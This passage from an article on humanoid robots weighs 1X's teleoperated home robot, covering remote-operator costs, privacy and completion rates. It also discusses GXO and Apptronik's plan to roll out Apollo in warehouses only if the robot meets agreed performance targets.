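The first robot's owner would be happy, although the model in both robots is equally poor. The completion rate would fall if the company handed more chores to the model before it was ready. A buyer therefore needs to know what share of chores the robot starts and finishes without remote help, and how that share changes from month to month.

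Cost limits how long 1X can rely on operators to do what the model cannot. If an operator costs $20 an hour and controls one robot at a time, the $499 monthly fee pays for about 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot. 1X could afford that for a few hundred early customers and treat it as the cost of collecting data, but with 100,000 customers it would need a better model or a much higher price.

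Customers also give up privacy, because a remote operator sees into the house and the company may keep the recordings. At the launch, 1X said that operators could connect only with the owner's approval, that owners could put rooms off limits, and that software could blur people in the picture. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told Stern that the company couldn't improve the product without its customers' data. Blurring people doesn't hide medicines on a shelf or letters on a desk, and a robot can't learn to clean rooms it has to avoid.

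### A contract that waits for results

GXO, an American logistics company, has taken a more cautious route with the humanoid maker Apptronik, its partner since 2024. The two have agreed to start expanded trials of the robot Apollo in working warehouses in 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The tasks include picking, packing, sorting, and moving boxes and containers. The companies will assess each task separately against agreed targets for productivity and safety. They intend to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years, starting in North America in late 2027, but only if Apollo meets the targets.

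GXO will use the robots as a service instead of buying them, which changes who loses money if the software lags. When Unitree delivers a G1 to a dance company, it has been paid even if the robot never learns to hold a cup. If Apollo drops boxes in a trial, Apptronik may never get the larger order. A robot half as efficient as a person, like the Walker S2, could still attract buyers who want to experiment, but would probably struggle to meet a warehouse's productivity target.

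The arrangement keeps Apptronik's volume low. Even if every trial succeeds, 1,000 robots over four years averages 250 a year, fewer than the industry now ships in two days. Its development loop will rely on a small number of machines, and each will cost more to build because of the lower volume. But nearly everything those machines record will come from work the customer wants done, including handling the damaged boxes and badly packed containers that a data-collection hall would have to stage.

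The trials could still go wrong in less obvious ways. Apptronik and GXO set the targets jointly and both proudly announced the partnership, so they may be tempted to choose easy tasks or adjust a target that proves hard to meet. "Up to 1,000" robots could also mean a few dozen. The companies haven't published the targets, so outsiders can't check Apollo's results against them and will have to judge by how many robots GXO keeps after the trials and for which tasks.
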